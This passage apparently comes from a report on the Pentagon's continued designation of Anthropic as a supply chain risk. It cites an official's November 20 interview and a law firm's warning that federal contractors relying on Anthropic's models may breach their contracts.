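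The department has kept its position. In a television interview on November 20, Michael again called Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for war or supply-chain work (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that, unless Anthropic wins, federal contractors that rely on its models risk breaching their contracts and losing the service. Those contractors need their own fallback, even though neither they nor Anthropic chose to end the relationship.
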